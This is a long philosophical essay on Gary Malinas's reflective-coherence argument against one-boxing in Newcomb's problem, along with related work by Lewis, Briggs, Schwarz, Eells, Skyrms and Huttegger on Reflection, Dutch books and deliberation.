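# Gary Malinas's argument from reflective coherence against one-boxing in Newcomb's problem

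## Newcomb's problem and what Malinas claims about it

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Two lines of reasoning that both look sound lead to opposite choices, and people who follow one seem to end up far richer than people who follow the other. In 1993 Gary Malinas, a philosopher at the University of Queensland, argued that the richer group is mistaken about its success. In his view, their credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) do not fit together over time, and someone could exploit this by offering them bets until their gains were gone.

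### The problem and its numbers

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, according to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Philosophers learned of it from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) traces his influence.

An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows all of this except the forecast, and she cares only about money.

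The amounts are Nozick's, and Weber (2016) notes in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* that later writers have largely kept them. The predictor's accuracy varies between versions of the problem. Here the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. Let M be the claim "the million is there".

| | M is true | M is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
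| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, judged by credences conditional on the act. If the agent supposes that she takes one box, her credence in M is 0.9. If she supposes that she takes both, it is 0.1. The evidential values are therefore:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
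- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing wins by $799,000, and it would still win if the predictor were much less than 90% accurate. The evidential gap is $1,000,000 times the difference between the two conditional credences, minus $1,000. One-boxing therefore comes out ahead whenever that difference exceeds 0.001, as it does even with a predictor who is right 50.1% of the time.

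Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act expected to bring about the best results, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. The agent cannot affect what is already in the box. So she uses a single credence in M, call it *p*, for both acts:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever *p* is. You can also see that taking both is better without doing any arithmetic, because the lower row of the table has the larger payoff in both columns.

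Arguing from a table in this way can go wrong, though. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who concludes that she shouldn't study because, whether she passes her exam or fails it, she will have more fun if she doesn't. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. Everyone agrees that the columns of the table must be independent of the acts, but the two theories disagree about what kind of independence is needed. An evidential theorist requires the agent's credence in M to stay the same whichever act she supposes she performs, which it doesn't in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist requires only that the act have no influence on M, and this condition is met. Each side can therefore accuse the other of making the student's mistake.

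Defenders of two-boxing also argue from what a better-informed person would believe. Suppose a friend of the agent has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would be better for her. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or holds the million. The agent knows this in advance, so she seems to have every reason to take both boxes without waiting for the signal.

Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes. No consensus has formed since, and new papers on the problem keep appearing. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates Nozick's two seemingly valid ways of reasoning, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives a new analysis of the problem.

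### The taunt and Lewis's reply

If many people face the problem, one-boxers will average about $900,000 and two-boxers about $101,000. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known answer is David Lewis's, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Lewis, a two-boxer, grants that two-boxers end up poorer but denies that this reflects badly on their choices. He argues that the typical two-boxer had no million to take when she chose, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational. He follows Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early causal decision theorists, in holding that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. He suggests the word "pre-rewarded", since the money is in place before anybody acts and the irrational act does nothing to bring it about.

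*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with a comparison. People who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket will not make anyone rich. Similarly, the one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 and the two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 had different options. The one-boxer was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the two-boxer was choosing between nothing and $1,000.

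Lewis claims less in his paper than its reputation as a rebuttal suggests. He then asks whether one-boxers have to accept his moral and concludes, with regret, that they don't. His argument shows what a better reply to the taunt would need to do.

He imagines that the predictor changes sides. From now on the predictor will leave the million only on forecasting that the agent will do whatever *evidential* decision theory condemns. If such a case were possible, one-boxers would have to admit that a predictor can enrich irrationality by their own standard too. There are three possibilities, and Lewis finds a contradiction in each:

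- Suppose evidential decision theory condemns one-boxing. Then one-boxing is a nearly certain sign of the million, and evidential decision theory recommends it after all.
- Suppose it condemns two-boxing. Then two-boxing is the sign of the million, and the theory recommends that.
- Suppose it ranks the two acts equally. Then the predictor never leaves a million, two-boxing is better by $1,000, and the acts are not equal.

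It is therefore impossible for an agent to expect a large pre-reward only for a choice that is irrational by evidential standards, because that expectation would make the choice rational by those standards. Lewis calls the dispute a standoff, since one-boxers can consistently treat the riches as a sign of good sense and two-boxers can consistently dismiss them.

The debate has continued in much the same terms. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents it as a dialogue in which the two-boxer objects that her opponent compares the fortunes of people who had different opportunities. This is Lewis's objection, and a one-boxer who was unpersuaded by it in 1981 has no obvious reason to accept it now.

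### Malinas's different reply

Malinas's paper, "Reflective Coherence and Newcomb Problems: A Simple Solution", appeared in 1993 in *Theory and Decision* 35(2), 151–166. In its abstract, reproduced in the PhilPeople directory, Malinas starts from the question of why two-boxers aren't rich. He answers that one-boxers have "a false sense of advantage" because the credences they use while deliberating differ from those they will hold when they act. He argues that one-boxers therefore violate the Principle of Reflection and are exposed to a dynamic Dutch book, through which they will lose whatever they win.

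The Principle of Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed, requires, roughly, that one's present credences agree with those one expects to have later. A dynamic Dutch book is a set of bets offered at different times, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss.

The account here rests on that abstract, so the following four premises are a reconstruction of the argument and not Malinas's own list.

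1. Rational credences obey the Principle of Reflection.
2. One-boxers deliberate with credences that differ from those they will have when they act.
3. This difference violates Reflection and exposes one-boxers to a dynamic Dutch book.
4. The Dutch book takes away what one-boxers gain by one-boxing.

Malinas concludes that one-boxing has no real advantage. If he is right, the taunt rests on the false presupposition that one-boxers stay rich.

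Lewis accepts that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers but disputes that this shows one-boxing to be rational. Malinas makes the bolder claim that they don't end up richer, which has an obvious appeal for two-boxers tired of the standoff. One-boxers can dismiss arguments about causation, since they doubt that it matters to rational choice in the way Lewis thinks, but they can hardly dismiss a guaranteed loss of money when they have made money the test themselves. Malinas's reply is also more vulnerable than Lewis's, because it fails if one-boxers can keep a substantial part of their winnings, while Lewis's would hold however rich they became.

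The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise. The first three could all be true of someone who stayed very rich, since a person with badly matched credences might lose only $50 to a clever bettor and still have most of a million dollars. The conclusion follows only if the losses are comparable to the advantage of one-boxing, which is $799,000 by the evidential calculation.

The second premise also has a difficulty. Lewis remarks, in answering an objection to his impossibility argument, that someone who is still deliberating is not yet sure what he will do. If so, nearly everyone's credences shift between deliberation and action, including two-boxers'. Malinas needs a mismatch that only one-boxers have, or at least one that is a problem only for them. He does not specify in the abstract which credences he means. They might be about the million, about the act, or about the million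 on the supposition of the act.

In one simple case, a one-boxer does pay to avoid a foreseeable change in her own beliefs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets it as an exercise: before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless she pays 100,000. Suppose the sum is in dollars and the predictor remains 90% accurate despite the threat. If she refuses, she will see the contents and then prefer both boxes, whatever she sees. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so refusing is worth about $101,000 to her. If she pays and takes one box, she can expect $900,000 − $100,000 = $800,000, so she should pay, according to evidential decision theory.

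A two-boxer will find it absurd to pay $100,000 to stay ignorant. The case gives some support to the idea that a one-boxer's present and later opinions can differ at a cost to her. But it doesn't support the fourth premise, because after paying she still expects to leave with nearly eight times as much as she would have by refusing.

Malinas returns in later work to the idea of an apparent advantage that vanishes on inspection. The 2006 abstract of his paper on the two-envelope paradox, listed on PhilPeople, calls the appearance of advantage a chimera. In that puzzle, a person always seems to gain by swapping one sealed envelope for another. The illusion there comes from a faulty model of the decision, whereas in the Newcomb paper he attributes it to the one-boxers' credences.

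### Sources and reception

According to citation indexes, Malinas's paper cites Patrick Maher's "Diachronic Rationality" (1992), published in *Philosophy of Science*. Maher asks why anyone should think Reflection is a requirement of rationality, and he illustrates the Dutch book argument that van Fraassen and Michael Goldstein had given for it. That argument links Malinas's first premise to his third. If violating Reflection always exposes a person to a sure loss, and a rational person is never exposed to a sure loss, then rational people obey Reflection.

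The other is Richard Jeffrey's *Judgmental Probability and Objective Chance* (1986), published in *Erkenntnis*. Jeffrey is an important figure on the opposing side because Lewis attributes to one-boxers the theory in Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*.

No later discussion of Malinas's paper has been found. The long bibliography in *Newcomb's Problem* (Ahmed 2018), a Cambridge collection on the puzzle, omits it but lists another paper on Newcomb's problem, by N. Jacobi, from the same 1993 volume of *Theory and Decision*. This neglect is poor evidence against Malinas's argument, but it suggests that nobody has tested the argument in print.

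Later philosophers have nevertheless used similar ideas. Frank Arntzenius argued that evidential decision theory breaks a reflection principle for *desires*, on which the value one now sets on an act should equal the average of the values one may set on it later, weighted by one's present credences. With the numbers above, the agent's present evidential valuation favours one-boxing by $799,000. But whatever she learns is in the opaque box, she will then value two-boxing $1,000 above one-boxing, so her expected later valuation favours two-boxing by the same amount.

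Discussing Arntzenius's argument, Schwarz remarks that it would be surprising if evidential decision theory violated a reflection principle for valuations, because one would then expect it to violate the principle for belief as well. Malinas had already accused one-boxers of violating the principle for belief. But his argument needs a clash between present and future credences, and a clash between present and future valuations does not by itself amount to one.

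Other writers have used coherence arguments against two-boxers. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a scenario in which an agent who follows causal decision theory loses money in expectation on a single choice, and extend it into a dynamic Dutch book. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also treat the puzzle as a question of how to decide coherently, and they favour taking one box.

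## Whether one-boxers violate the Principle of Reflection

Malinas accuses one-boxers of breaking a particular rule, so it helps to state the rule exactly. Let P0 be a person's credences now and P1 her credences at some later time. For any claim X and any number r, the Principle of Reflection requires that:

P0(X given that P1(X) = r) = r

If an agent supposes that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain, then on that supposition she should be 70% confident of rain now, treating her later self as an expert.

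People rarely know what they will believe later, so in practice Reflection matters mainly because it implies that a person's present credence in a claim X must equal her expected later credence in X. Her present credence is an average of her credences in X on each supposition about her later opinion, weighted by how likely she thinks each supposition is, and Reflection sets each of those credences equal to the later opinion itself. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, give the example of an agent who has credence 0.5 in a claim F. Her credence in another claim E will be 0.6 if she learns that F is true and 0.2 if she learns that F is false, so her credence in E should now be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

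Reflection is therefore compatible with large changes of mind. The agent in the example is certain that her credence in E will move by 0.2, but she can't say in which direction.

### The case for Reflection and a counterexample

Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection with a dynamic Dutch book. By the time of *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), two years after Malinas's paper, he no longer wanted to rest the principle on bets, because he thought that such arguments might assume too simple a theory of decision. He turned instead to a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain in the evening and revises the figure overnight for the morning news. Suppose we study the forecaster's procedures and find that every possible set of overnight data will bring the figure below 20%. The evening forecast is then plainly flawed, whether or not anyone bets on it, because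 people who have to plan in the evening want the best available estimate of what the forecaster will say in the morning, and 50% can't be the best estimate of a figure that is sure to be below 20%.

The principle van Fraassen draws from this case is weaker than the equation above. It requires only that one's present opinion lie within the range of opinions one thinks one may come to have.

Both versions give implausible results when a person expects her later opinions to be unreliable. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses David Christensen's example of a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will soon take LSQ, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. That is unreasonable, since taking the drug is no evidence that you can fly. Forgetting creates a similar problem. A person eating spaghetti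 tonight may know that in a year she will remember only that she had spaghetti about one night in ten, but she shouldn't lower her credence that she is eating it now to 0.1.

Some philosophers have concluded from such cases that dynamic Dutch book arguments are unsound in general, as Rescorla (2016) recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. That is a high price, because philosophers use the same kind of argument to defend conditionalising, the standard rule for learning from evidence. (To conditionalise on E is to change one's credences to what they were conditional on E.)

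Briggs avoids this consequence by restricting Reflection. The restricted principle applies only to an agent who is certain that she will conditionalise on what she learns and that what she learns will be true. Given some idealising assumptions, such as that she knows her own credences, the principle follows from the probability axioms. The things she might learn can be listed so that exactly one item is true. If she conditionalises, her later credence in X will be r just when she learns an item conditional on which her current credence in X is r. So supposing that her later credence will be r amounts to supposing that one of those items is true, and on that supposition her credence in X is r.

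An agent who expects to fall short of this standard should correct for the expected error. On Briggs's account, she subtracts from r the amount by which she expects r to exceed what her evidence will support. In the flying case, this correction cancels the drug's effect, so her credence does not change.

Malinas's first premise, that rational credences obey Reflection, is therefore too strong. But he may need only the restricted version. Nobody has drugged the agent in Newcomb's problem, and we can stipulate that she remembers everything and learns only truths. His argument then depends on whether one-boxers conditionalise.

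### Three agents

Suppose Ada, Bea and Cora each face the boxes and are undecided, with credence 0.5 that they will take one box and 0.5 that they will take both. Let M be the claim that the million is in the opaque box. Each has credence 0.9 in M on the supposition that she takes one box, and 0.1 on the supposition that she takes both, so her overall credence in M is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The three differ in what happens to their credences between deliberating and acting.

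Ada makes up her mind, notices what she is doing and conditionalises on it. If she takes one box, her credence in M rises to 0.9, and if she takes both, it falls to 0.1. She thinks she is equally likely to do either, so her expected later credence is 0.5, which is her present credence. She also satisfies the stricter condition in the equation. Her later credence will be 0.9 just when she takes one box, and her present credence in M conditional on taking one box is already 0.9.

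Ada's case is a problem for Malinas's second premise, the mismatch between deliberation and action, because she is the most straightforward kind of one-boxer. She values one-boxing using a credence of 0.9, which is also the credence she will have if she one-boxes. A causal decision theorist with the same opinions fits his description better. She values two-boxing at $501,000, using her overall credence of 0.5 in M, but as she takes both boxes her credence drops to 0.1 and the value drops to $101,000. This doesn't make her irrational, since she expected the change and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 at either credence. So a gap between the credences someone deliberates with and those she acts with is neither peculiar to one-boxers nor a breach of Reflection.

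Bea learns something about herself before she acts. Suppose that the predictor works by detecting people's motives. It puts the million in the box just when it detects a motive to take one box, and people follow their motives 90% of the time. Her credences while she is still ignorant of her motive are:

| Bea's motive | Bea's act | Is the million there? | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To take one box | Takes one box | Yes | 0.45 |
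| To take one box | Takes both | Yes | 0.05 |
| To take both | Takes one box | No | 0.05 |
| To take both | Takes both | No | 0.45 |

When Bea discovers her motive and conditionalises on it, her credence in M goes to 1 or 0. She thinks the two equally likely, so her expected later credence is again 0.5 and Reflection holds. Once she knows her motive, her act gives her no further evidence about the box, which is the idea behind Eells's tickle defence.

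Bea's credence in M given that she takes one box is 0.9 before the discovery and will be 1 or 0 afterwards. A two-boxer might still suspect a breach of Reflection, because the plain average of 1 and 0 is 0.5 and Bea has used a conditional credence that she can expect to lose. She has, but her 0.9 should be compared with the average on the supposition that she takes one box. On that supposition, she should think it 90% likely that her motive is to take one box, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, as it should be. Any agent who conditionalises will pass this test, and failing to match the plain average is not grounds for calling her incoherent.

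Cora foresees that when she acts her credence in M will be 0.5, whichever act she performs. Perhaps she will tell herself at the last moment that the contents of the box are settled and that her choice can't affect them. Her overall credence in M satisfies Reflection, since it is 0.5 now and will be 0.5 later. But her credence conditional on her act violates it, because supposing that she takes one box, she now has credence 0.9 in M but expects to have credence 0.5 when she acts.

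The fault is easier to see in Cora's credence that the predictor has forecast her choice correctly. That credence is now 0.9. When she acts, she will know what she has chosen, but she will be only 50% confident that the million is where it would be if the forecast were correct. So she can be certain now that her credence in a correct forecast will fall to 0.5. This is an ordinary breach of Reflection, and it arises because she doesn't conditionalise on her choice.

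Zollman and Dorst describe an agent with a similar fault. If a fair coin lands heads, she will learn that it did, but if it lands tails, her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her expected later credence in heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although her present credence is 0.5. They judge her incoherent if she always knows her own credences, because a bettor can exploit her. Cora is at risk of the same exploitation.

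Malinas locates the illusion in Cora's deliberation, but Briggs's correction implies that her later credence is the mistaken one. Cora expects her later credence in a correct forecast to be 0.4 lower than her evidence will support, so she should add 0.4 to it, which returns her to 0.9. Maher had drawn a related distinction in the paper that Malinas cites: Reflection is not itself a requirement of rationality, but going through with a shift that violates it can be irrational. If Cora repairs her mistake by conditionalising on her act, she is then in Ada's position and can take one box without violating Reflection.

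So one-boxing alone does not violate Reflection about credences. None of the calculations above depends on which decision theory the three women accept. A two-boxer can agree that the conditional credences are 0.9 and 0.1, and she can fail to conditionalise on her act, as Cora does.

To defend his second premise, Malinas would need to show that one-boxers are bound to end up like Cora and that two-boxers are not. It isn't enough to point out that the box is already filled when one-boxers act, because they knew that all along, so it gives them no reason to change their credences. Evidential decision theory also allows its followers to conditionalise on their acts. Malinas might instead have had Bea's situation in mind, in which one-boxing loses its news value once she knows her motive. But the change there is in how she ranks her options, and he would need a principle about preferences to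 object to it.

### A principle that one-boxers do violate

Schwarz defends such a principle in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He argues that if you prefer A to B conditional on every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B now. One-boxers violate this when the question is what the opaque box holds, since they would prefer taking both boxes on either answer.

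Schwarz offers two reasons for the principle. One is that a person who violates it can't carry out the plan she likes best. Suppose she registers a choice, then learns the answer to the question, and may then switch for a small fee. The plan she likes best is to register B and stick to it, but whatever she learns, she will pay to switch to A.

His other reason starts from the idea that we can judge an option by what the agent knows or by all the facts. We usually have to weigh probabilities because we don't know which option the facts favour. If we do know, our remaining ignorance should make no practical difference. Spencer and Wells base their case for two-boxing in *Why Take Both Boxes?* on a similar idea. They define an option's actual value as the value of the outcome that would result from choosing it. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know the actual value of either option, but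 she knows that two-boxing has the higher one. The usual argument for two-boxing appeals to causal dominance, the rule against choosing an option that is worse than another in every state the agent can't influence. Spencer and Wells think their argument is better because they believe that rule has counterexamples.

Schwarz's earlier post *Desire Reflection* may seem to let a two-boxer use the breach about preferences to prove a breach about credences. It sketches a proof that, for agents who expect no mental mishaps, Reflection about belief entails a version of Reflection about desire, which says that on the supposition that you will later value an act at x, you should value it at x now.

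One-boxers satisfy this version, however. If an agent supposes that she will learn that the million is there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 to her now, just as it will be then. She violates the averaged version that Arntzenius (2007) uses in *No Regrets*, where he argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Her present evidential value for one-boxing is $900,000, but the average of her later values, weighted by her present credences, is 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000. The averaged version follows from the conditional one for credences but not for evidential values, because supposing that she takes one box changes the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The same change of weights explained why Bea was innocent.

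An evidentialist can therefore admit that one-boxers' preferences violate the principle but deny that this is a fault. If preferring an act means finding it better news, the principle is false. Ahmed shows this with a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when we pool the groups. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers both among people who find the million and among people who find nothing, but one-boxers do better overall because most of them find the million. Schwarz accepts that the principle fails for news value, but concludes that news value is the wrong measure for choosing an act, which the evidentialist denies.

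Ahmed also has a reply meant to persuade people who haven't taken a side. In his example, you can spend your money on either armour or drink before tomorrow's battle. Armour would greatly improve your chance of surviving, so you should buy it. Now suppose a time-traveller tells you whether you will survive. If you are going to die, the armour is a waste of money, and if you are going to live, you don't need it. You would therefore prefer the drink whichever answer you got, but you should buy the armour if you don't have the answer.

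Schwarz disputes what you should do after hearing the news. If you learn that you will die and you decide against the armour, you should think it quite likely that you will die from a blow the armour would have stopped, so you can hardly be content with the decision. If you learn that you will survive, you may still want protection from injury. Even if you care only about survival and drink, buying the armour can still be reasonable, because if you expect to wear it, you can expect it to save you. He concludes that you don't have a settled preference for drink in both cases, and that the example is therefore not a counterexample.

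I doubt this exchange will change anyone's mind, and Schwarz himself suspects that intuitions about the armour will divide as they do about Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer could avoid the case by applying the principle only to questions whose answers the agent can't influence. The principle would then cover the contents of the box but not survival. But that restriction assumes that causal influence is what matters, which is the point in dispute, so a one-boxer has no more reason to accept the restricted principle than causal decision theory.

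### Coherence as an argument for one box

In 1988, Kelley argued in *Reflections on deliberative coherence* that a familiar dominance argument for taking both boxes conflicts with plausible constraints on rational agency. Viger, Hoefer and Viger develop a fuller argument in *The philosopher's paradox*. They take coherence to be a fit among a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions over time, rather than a relation between numbers, so they think we can't judge a decision apart from the psychology that produced it.

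They compare a decision to a golf swing. The ball is already in the air by the time a golfer follows through, so the follow-through seems not to matter. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she should swing hard and then stop, since this avoids further injury if she has hit the ball well, and following through won't help if she has hit it badly. But a person who swings intending to stop will hit the ball badly. In the same way, they argue, the agent's psychology shapes both the forecast and the choice, so if a person is going to take both boxes in the end, the predictor will already have been able to tell.

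This leads them to reject the claim that a successful one-boxer would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes, because they think her earlier psychology would then have been different too, and the opaque box would have been empty. Lewis's account of such conditionals holds the past fixed and imagines a tiny miracle just before the choice. They object that in Newcomb's problem this miracle would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last instant, which would disconnect her decision from her history and make it irrational. They add that their argument is not a defence of evidential decision theory, since it relies on the forecast and the act having a common cause. They also accept that if a friend whom the predictor had never assessed stood in for the agent at the last minute, the friend should take both boxes.

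Viger, Hoefer and Viger's argument has a gap much like the one in Malinas's. If a decision is rational only when it fits the agent's psychological history, then a lifelong two-boxer who suddenly takes one box is as incoherent as a one-boxer who suddenly takes both. They respond to this sort of worry by looking at the whole process. The agent, they say, should commit to one box from the start and then follow through, because that is the reliable way to get the million. Many two-boxers would agree that it pays to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast. But that advice comes too late for someone already facing the boxes with a two-boxer's history, and coherence with that history would have her take both.

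## Eells's tickle defence and Jeffrey's ratifiable acts

About a decade before Malinas's paper, two philosophers tried to show that evidential decision theory could itself recommend two-boxing. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires will no longer regard her act as evidence about what the opaque box contains. Richard Jeffrey, who created evidential decision theory, proposed that she judge each act by the credences she would have once she had made a final decision to perform it. Like Malinas, both rely on what the agent believes, or will believe, about her own choice, but neither accuses one-boxers of incoherence.

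### The tickle defence

The tickle defence is named after an imaginary signal. Suppose an agent feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, taking one box would give her no further evidence that the million is there, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both.

Eells thought that every rational agent has something as good as a tickle, because she can know her own beliefs and desires. There must be some fact about her, C, that influences her choice and also allows the predictor to forecast it. He assumed that C can lead a rational person to take one box only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one-boxing look best. Let R be a complete description of her beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the rest of the argument in a few lines. Given R, C makes no further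 difference to what she does:

P(one box given R and C) = P(one box given R and not C)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so given R, her act is no evidence about C. It was evidence about the million only because it was evidence about C. Therefore:

P(M given one box and R) = P(M given both boxes and R) = P(M given R)

An agent who is certain of R has the same credence in M whichever act she supposes, so taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more to her than taking one. She thus reaches the causal theorist's result using only evidential values.

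Evidentialists often use the tickle defence for a different problem, the Smoking Lesion, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise people who would enjoy smoking to abstain, since smoking is a sign of the gene, and almost everyone thinks this is bad advice. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, calls the defence the standard response and notes that Arif Ahmed endorses it. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that Ahmed nevertheless favours one-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem. These positions are compatible because a gene for smoking plausibly works through a craving that the smoker can notice, whereas Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor works.

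The predictor might, for example, detect more than beliefs and desires. In the earlier case of Bea, the forecast depended only on her motive, so once she knew her motive, her act was no further evidence. Suppose instead that the predictor can also foresee who will act against their motives, and that it predicts correctly for 90% of the people with any given motive. Even after Bea learns her motive, her credence in M will then be 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both, so under evidential decision theory she should still take one box.

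Eells considered a related possibility, that C might change the agent's decision rule without changing her beliefs or desires. He replied that she will expect whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, to overwhelm any such influence. But this is an assumption about her beliefs, and someone who has seen the predictor succeed with thousands of people, whatever motives they reported, might reasonably believe otherwise.

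Agents may also fail to know their own motives. Lewis conceded that Newcomb's problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought that decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that every decision theory is demanding. Causal decision theory requires credences about all the relevant causal relationships, which may be just as hard to get right. He thinks we should first compare the best versions of the two theories and ask later who can follow them. That is a fair way to compare theories, but it limits what the tickle defence can show about one-boxers. If an agent doesn't know her motives, her act is still evidence for her, and the defence gives her no reason to take both boxes.

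### Deliberation as a source of self-knowledge

An agent's beliefs change as she thinks about what to do, so it matters when she is supposed to know R. In 1984 Eells proposed that she learns it by deliberating. She calculates the value of each act, begins to lean towards one, recalculates given that leaning, and continues until nothing changes. Philosophers call what she learns about her own beliefs and desires a metatickle.

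Brian Skyrms, a causal decision theorist, had modelled such a process and found that it need not end in two-boxing. In his model, the agent's credence that she will take both boxes rises whenever two-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls whenever one-boxing does. To capture Eells's idea, he has the difference between P(M given one box) and P(M given both boxes) shrink to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

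Suppose she starts undecided, with the usual credences of 0.9 and 0.1. The gap is 0.8, so one-boxing looks much better and she leans towards it. This narrows the gap, and when it reaches 0.001 the acts are equally good and she stops. For illustration, let *q* be her credence that she will take both boxes, and let the gap be 3.2 × *q* × (1 − *q*). She then stops when she is about 99.97% sure that she will take one box. She would end up certain of two-boxing only if she started out more than 99.97% sure of it.

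Eells replied that people feel some urgency to act and so will avoid getting stuck in indecision. Huttegger objects that urgency isn't part of an agent's preferences, so Eells has in effect proposed a new decision theory. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead an agent to take both boxes. In the example above, an agent in a hurry would presumably take one box, since she is already almost sure that she will.

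Huttegger changes a different part of the model by letting the conditional credences approach each other as deliberation goes on, however sure the agent is about her act. She may lean towards one box at first, but once the gap between the credences falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher value. She then starts to lean towards taking both boxes and eventually becomes certain that she will. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop deliberating just because the acts are tied. While her act is still evidence about the box, she may have more to learn, and any further narrowing of the gap will break the tie in favour of two-boxing.

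The result depends on the assumption that thinking narrows the gap. Huttegger accepts that it won't always do so, for instance if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. He says such an agent lacks "integrity", meaning that she doesn't think her choice rests purely on her credences, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. He thinks decision theory applies most naturally to agents who have integrity. But a one-boxer may see nothing wrong with believing that someone else understands her better than she understands herself, and Huttegger agrees that this belief isn't irrational on its face.

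The agent in this model may also be incoherent. In the simplest version, the two conditional credences always add up to 1, so they meet at 0.5. The agent ends up certain that she will take both boxes but only 50% confident that the predictor foresaw it. Her credence in a correct forecast has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, as Cora's did, and if she can foresee the drop, she violates Reflection. Huttegger regards the 0.5 as an artefact of the simplification. If the two credences can vary separately, they might meet at 0.1, and her confidence in the predictor would then end at its original 0.9.

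Skyrms (1990) uses a dynamic Dutch book in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* to prove that no such model can reconcile the two theories in every case. In his example, a demon rewards an agent for doing what it predicted. The first act yields 1 if the demon predicted it, the second yields 2 if the demon predicted that, and a wrong prediction yields nothing. The agent is undecided but has credence 0 that the demon is wrong. She must keep that credence at 0, because otherwise a bettor could get a bet on a wrong prediction from her for nothing and later sell it back to her at a positive price. The evidential values of the acts therefore stay at 1 and 2 while she deliberates. But if she settles on the first act, she will be certain that the demon predicted it, and the causal values will be 1 for the first act and 0 for the second, so the two theories will still disagree.

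The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. An undecided agent who has zero credence that the forecast is wrong can't coherently raise that credence later, so her act remains perfect evidence about what is in the box throughout her deliberation. Malinas uses coherence over time against one-boxers, but here it prevents a one-boxer from becoming a two-boxer in the way Eells describes.

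Khan finds that Huttegger's model also has trouble with Death in Damascus. In this problem, Death has predicted which city a woman will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs 1. Staying and fleeing have equal evidential value when:

P(Death in Aleppo given she stays) + P(Death in Aleppo given she flees) = 0.9

If the two credences approach each other at the same speed, their sum never changes, so her starting point determines what she does. With credences of 0.01 and 0.99, the sum is 1 and she stays. Some causal theorists would say she should instead flee with a probability of about 0.474. This difficulty does not arise in Newcomb's problem, because the tie there depends on the difference between the credences, which deliberation shrinks.

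### The Popcorn Problem

Even when deliberation makes act and state independent, the agent may choose badly. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes someone in a cinema who would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. Going to the lobby for nothing would be very bad, so she should stay in her seat. She also believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice consciously, exactly when there is popcorn to buy. She is highly suggestible and nearly sure that she will go if and only if the signal makes her. Going would therefore be an almost certain sign of popcorn, so she should go according to evidential decision theory.

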